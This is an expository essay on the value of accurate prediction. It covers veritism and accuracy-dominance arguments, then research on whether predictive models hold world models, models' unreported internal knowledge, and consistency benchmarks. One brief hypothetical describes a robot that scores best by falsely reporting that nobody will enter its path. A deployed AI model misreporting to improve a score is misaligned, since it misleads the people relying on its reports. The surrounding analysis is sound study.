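On the opposing view, an accurate prediction lacks nothing of value in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, many philosophers are drawn to the idea that rules for forming beliefs are worth following because they help people have accurate ones. Goldman defends a version called veritism, in which true belief is the basic good and justification matters because it tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, the only problem with the robot in the showroom is that it will be wrong at the next curtain.

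The view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method has to explain why knowledge seems better than a lucky true belief. Olsson calls this the value problem. If a belief is already true, a reliable source seems to add nothing, just as a good cup of coffee tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. In 2009 Goldman and Olsson replied that a reliable method also makes further true beliefs more likely, as a reliable machine makes more good coffee likely. This reply is strong for an agent that makes thousands of predictions a second.

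James Joyce, Richard Pettigrew and others extend the view to probabilities. In Joyce's dominance argument for obeying the laws of probability, discussed earlier, giving 0.6 to both rain and no rain is less accurate than giving 0.5 to each, whether or not it rains.

A picture shows why this works for the Brier score. Plot the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. The truth is either the point (1, 0) or the point (0, 1), and the probabilities that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is

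$$0.52 = \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{distance to the line}} + \underbrace{0.50}_{\text{distance along the line}}$$

Moving to the line therefore improves the score by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Related arguments are meant to show that accuracy also explains why people should update their beliefs on evidence in a particular way. If these arguments succeed, rules that seemed to be about justification follow from the pursuit of accuracy alone.

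The dominance argument depends on which score is used, which is disputed, and it shows very little about any one prediction. It only rules out beliefs that score worse than some alternative in every possible case. A robot that assigns 0.5 to contact and 0.5 to no contact everywhere obeys the laws of probability, so the argument does not rule out its beliefs.

Hilary Greaves raised a more serious objection, using a case in which a bad belief buys accuracy elsewhere. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a playhouse, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − p/2, where p is the probability Emily gives to the child she can see. She can give the other ten whatever probabilities are most accurate:

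| Emily's probability for the child in front of her | Error for that child | Chance that each of the others comes out | Expected error for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily gets a better total Brier score if she denies the existence of a child who is right in front of her. This seems plainly irrational, yet someone who cared only about total accuracy would do it. Causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it causes, doesn't avoid this result, because Emily's belief causes the other children to come out.

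The robot in the busy hall had the same incentive when it scored best by reporting that nobody would step into its path. One reply is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so we should compare beliefs while holding the world fixed. If Emily gives probability 1 to the child she sees and 0.5 to each of the others, no other probabilities would be more accurate in her resulting situation. This reply gives the right answer, but it weakens the claim that accuracy is a good to be promoted, because anyone who makes that claim needs a further reason not to promote accuracy by changing the world.

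Even if only accuracy matters, an agent needs to be accurate in situations it hasn't encountered yet. A good score on familiar situations may be poor evidence that it will be, so researchers have looked for ways to test how the agent produces its predictions.

### A city map behind the predictions

Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, argue that single predictions lack generality and so have no meaning by themselves. They suggest that an agent might supply that generality by building predictions into a model of its environment. But an accurate predictor doesn't necessarily contain such a model.

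In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each turn from the ride's origin, destination and earlier turns. Almost 100 per cent of the predicted turns were legal. A model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

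Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why legal moves are weak evidence that a player is keeping track of the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player who ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead than the next turn. If two rides reach the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations for both. They call this compression. A related measure, distinction, is whether the model identifies continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. They also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones to imitate detours.

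| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with 10 per cent detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both measures. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

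Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree about the random-route model in *World Modeling in Transformers*, based on its internal activity. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A simple readout also gave the correct next intersection for 89 per cent of legal moves. To check that the model used this information, they edited its activity as if the taxi were at a different intersection. In 93 per cent of 200 tests, the model then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination, which it never did without the edit.

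So the model had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. This happened most often late in a ride when the destination was still far away, a situation that was rare in training. Of 146 pairs of rides in the compression test, 94 failed, yet the model's internal activity gave the correct intersection at the end of both rides in every pair. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, the model's success rate on their detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent and its compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, though many failures remained.

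The original criticism still seems right for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in those models to the same standard. The models planned ordinary trips very well, but a few detours were enough to show that their maps were poor.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well without being able to answer closely related questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's mass, divided by the square of the distance between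 them.

The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a learner given the true masses, positions and velocities.

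The comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model that sees only positions can hardly learn the mass. But the distance is easy to work out from the positions, and three of the five formulas left it out. Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing Newton's law. The model may know something about orbits, but the experiment shows that it can predict them accurately and still fail to use the same physics elsewhere.

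Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained models to predict moves, then fine-tuned one of them to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept little information beyond what it needed to predict moves, as Grimm and colleagues' theory of value equivalence would suggest.

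### Agents that must have a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, and its choice shows what it has learned. As a simplified example, suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's pushes. The robot will push ten times, and must first choose whether to aim for more than six openings or for six or fewer. A competent robot chooses more than six, which has a 65 per cent chance. If the choice is between more than seven and seven or fewer, it chooses seven or fewer, which has a 62 per cent chance. The point at which it switches shows that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, although nobody asked the robot for a probability.

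Let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals, and let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If an action has a true probability P of leading to some outcome, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The limit is about 0.07 for a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of up to 101 steps. It shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

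The guarantee is weaker for rare events. The delivery robot from earlier tips over on 1 per cent of its fast trips. With the same failure rate and length of goals, the limit on the error is 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could stay within the limit while treating a fall as impossible. There is also no guarantee for an agent that only pursues immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

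Their theorem is consistent with the taxi results. The models trained on shortest routes did one narrow task well and failed when it changed slightly, so they weren't general agents in this sense. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of a finite world whose rules don't change, and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the result to worlds the agent can only partly observe.

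In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they don't claim to have shown what an agent knows. An accurate model can be implicit in an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use it to plan.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

So far we have treated an agent's output as its prediction, but a model may contain better information than it outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. They pair each wording of the right answer with each wrong answer, and define a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which it ranks the right answer higher. Two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that ranks five of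 them correctly scores 0.83.

They calculated this in two ways. The external measures used the probabilities the model gave to words, for example when it wrote an answer or judged whether one was true. The internal measure used a simple classifier, trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. Across three language models, the internal measure found 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best external one. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for a Llama model to 57 per cent for a Gemma model.

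For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues could add the right answer to the list of answers to rank because they already knew it. A user who sees only the model's answers would have no way to find it.

This resembles blindsight, in that the information is there but doesn't reach the report. It also means an outsider can sometimes check what Murphy called consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. But the classifier may not be reading the model's judgement. Richens and colleagues warn that with methods of this kind, the knowledge may lie partly in the tool trained to find it. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in today's largest models.

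### Right once and right every time

The barn case suggests another test, which is to change the situation slightly and see whether the answer is still right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

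The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the related questions in a group. The gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right consistently was 8 percentage points for the most reliable model and 80 for the least reliable.

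Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The questions also make models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

A person who relies on a model for a long series of simple tasks needs it to be right every time, and accuracy on single attempts can overstate how likely that is. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. For example, a model that gives the wrong number of steaming mugs may be able to count but unable to see which ones are steaming.
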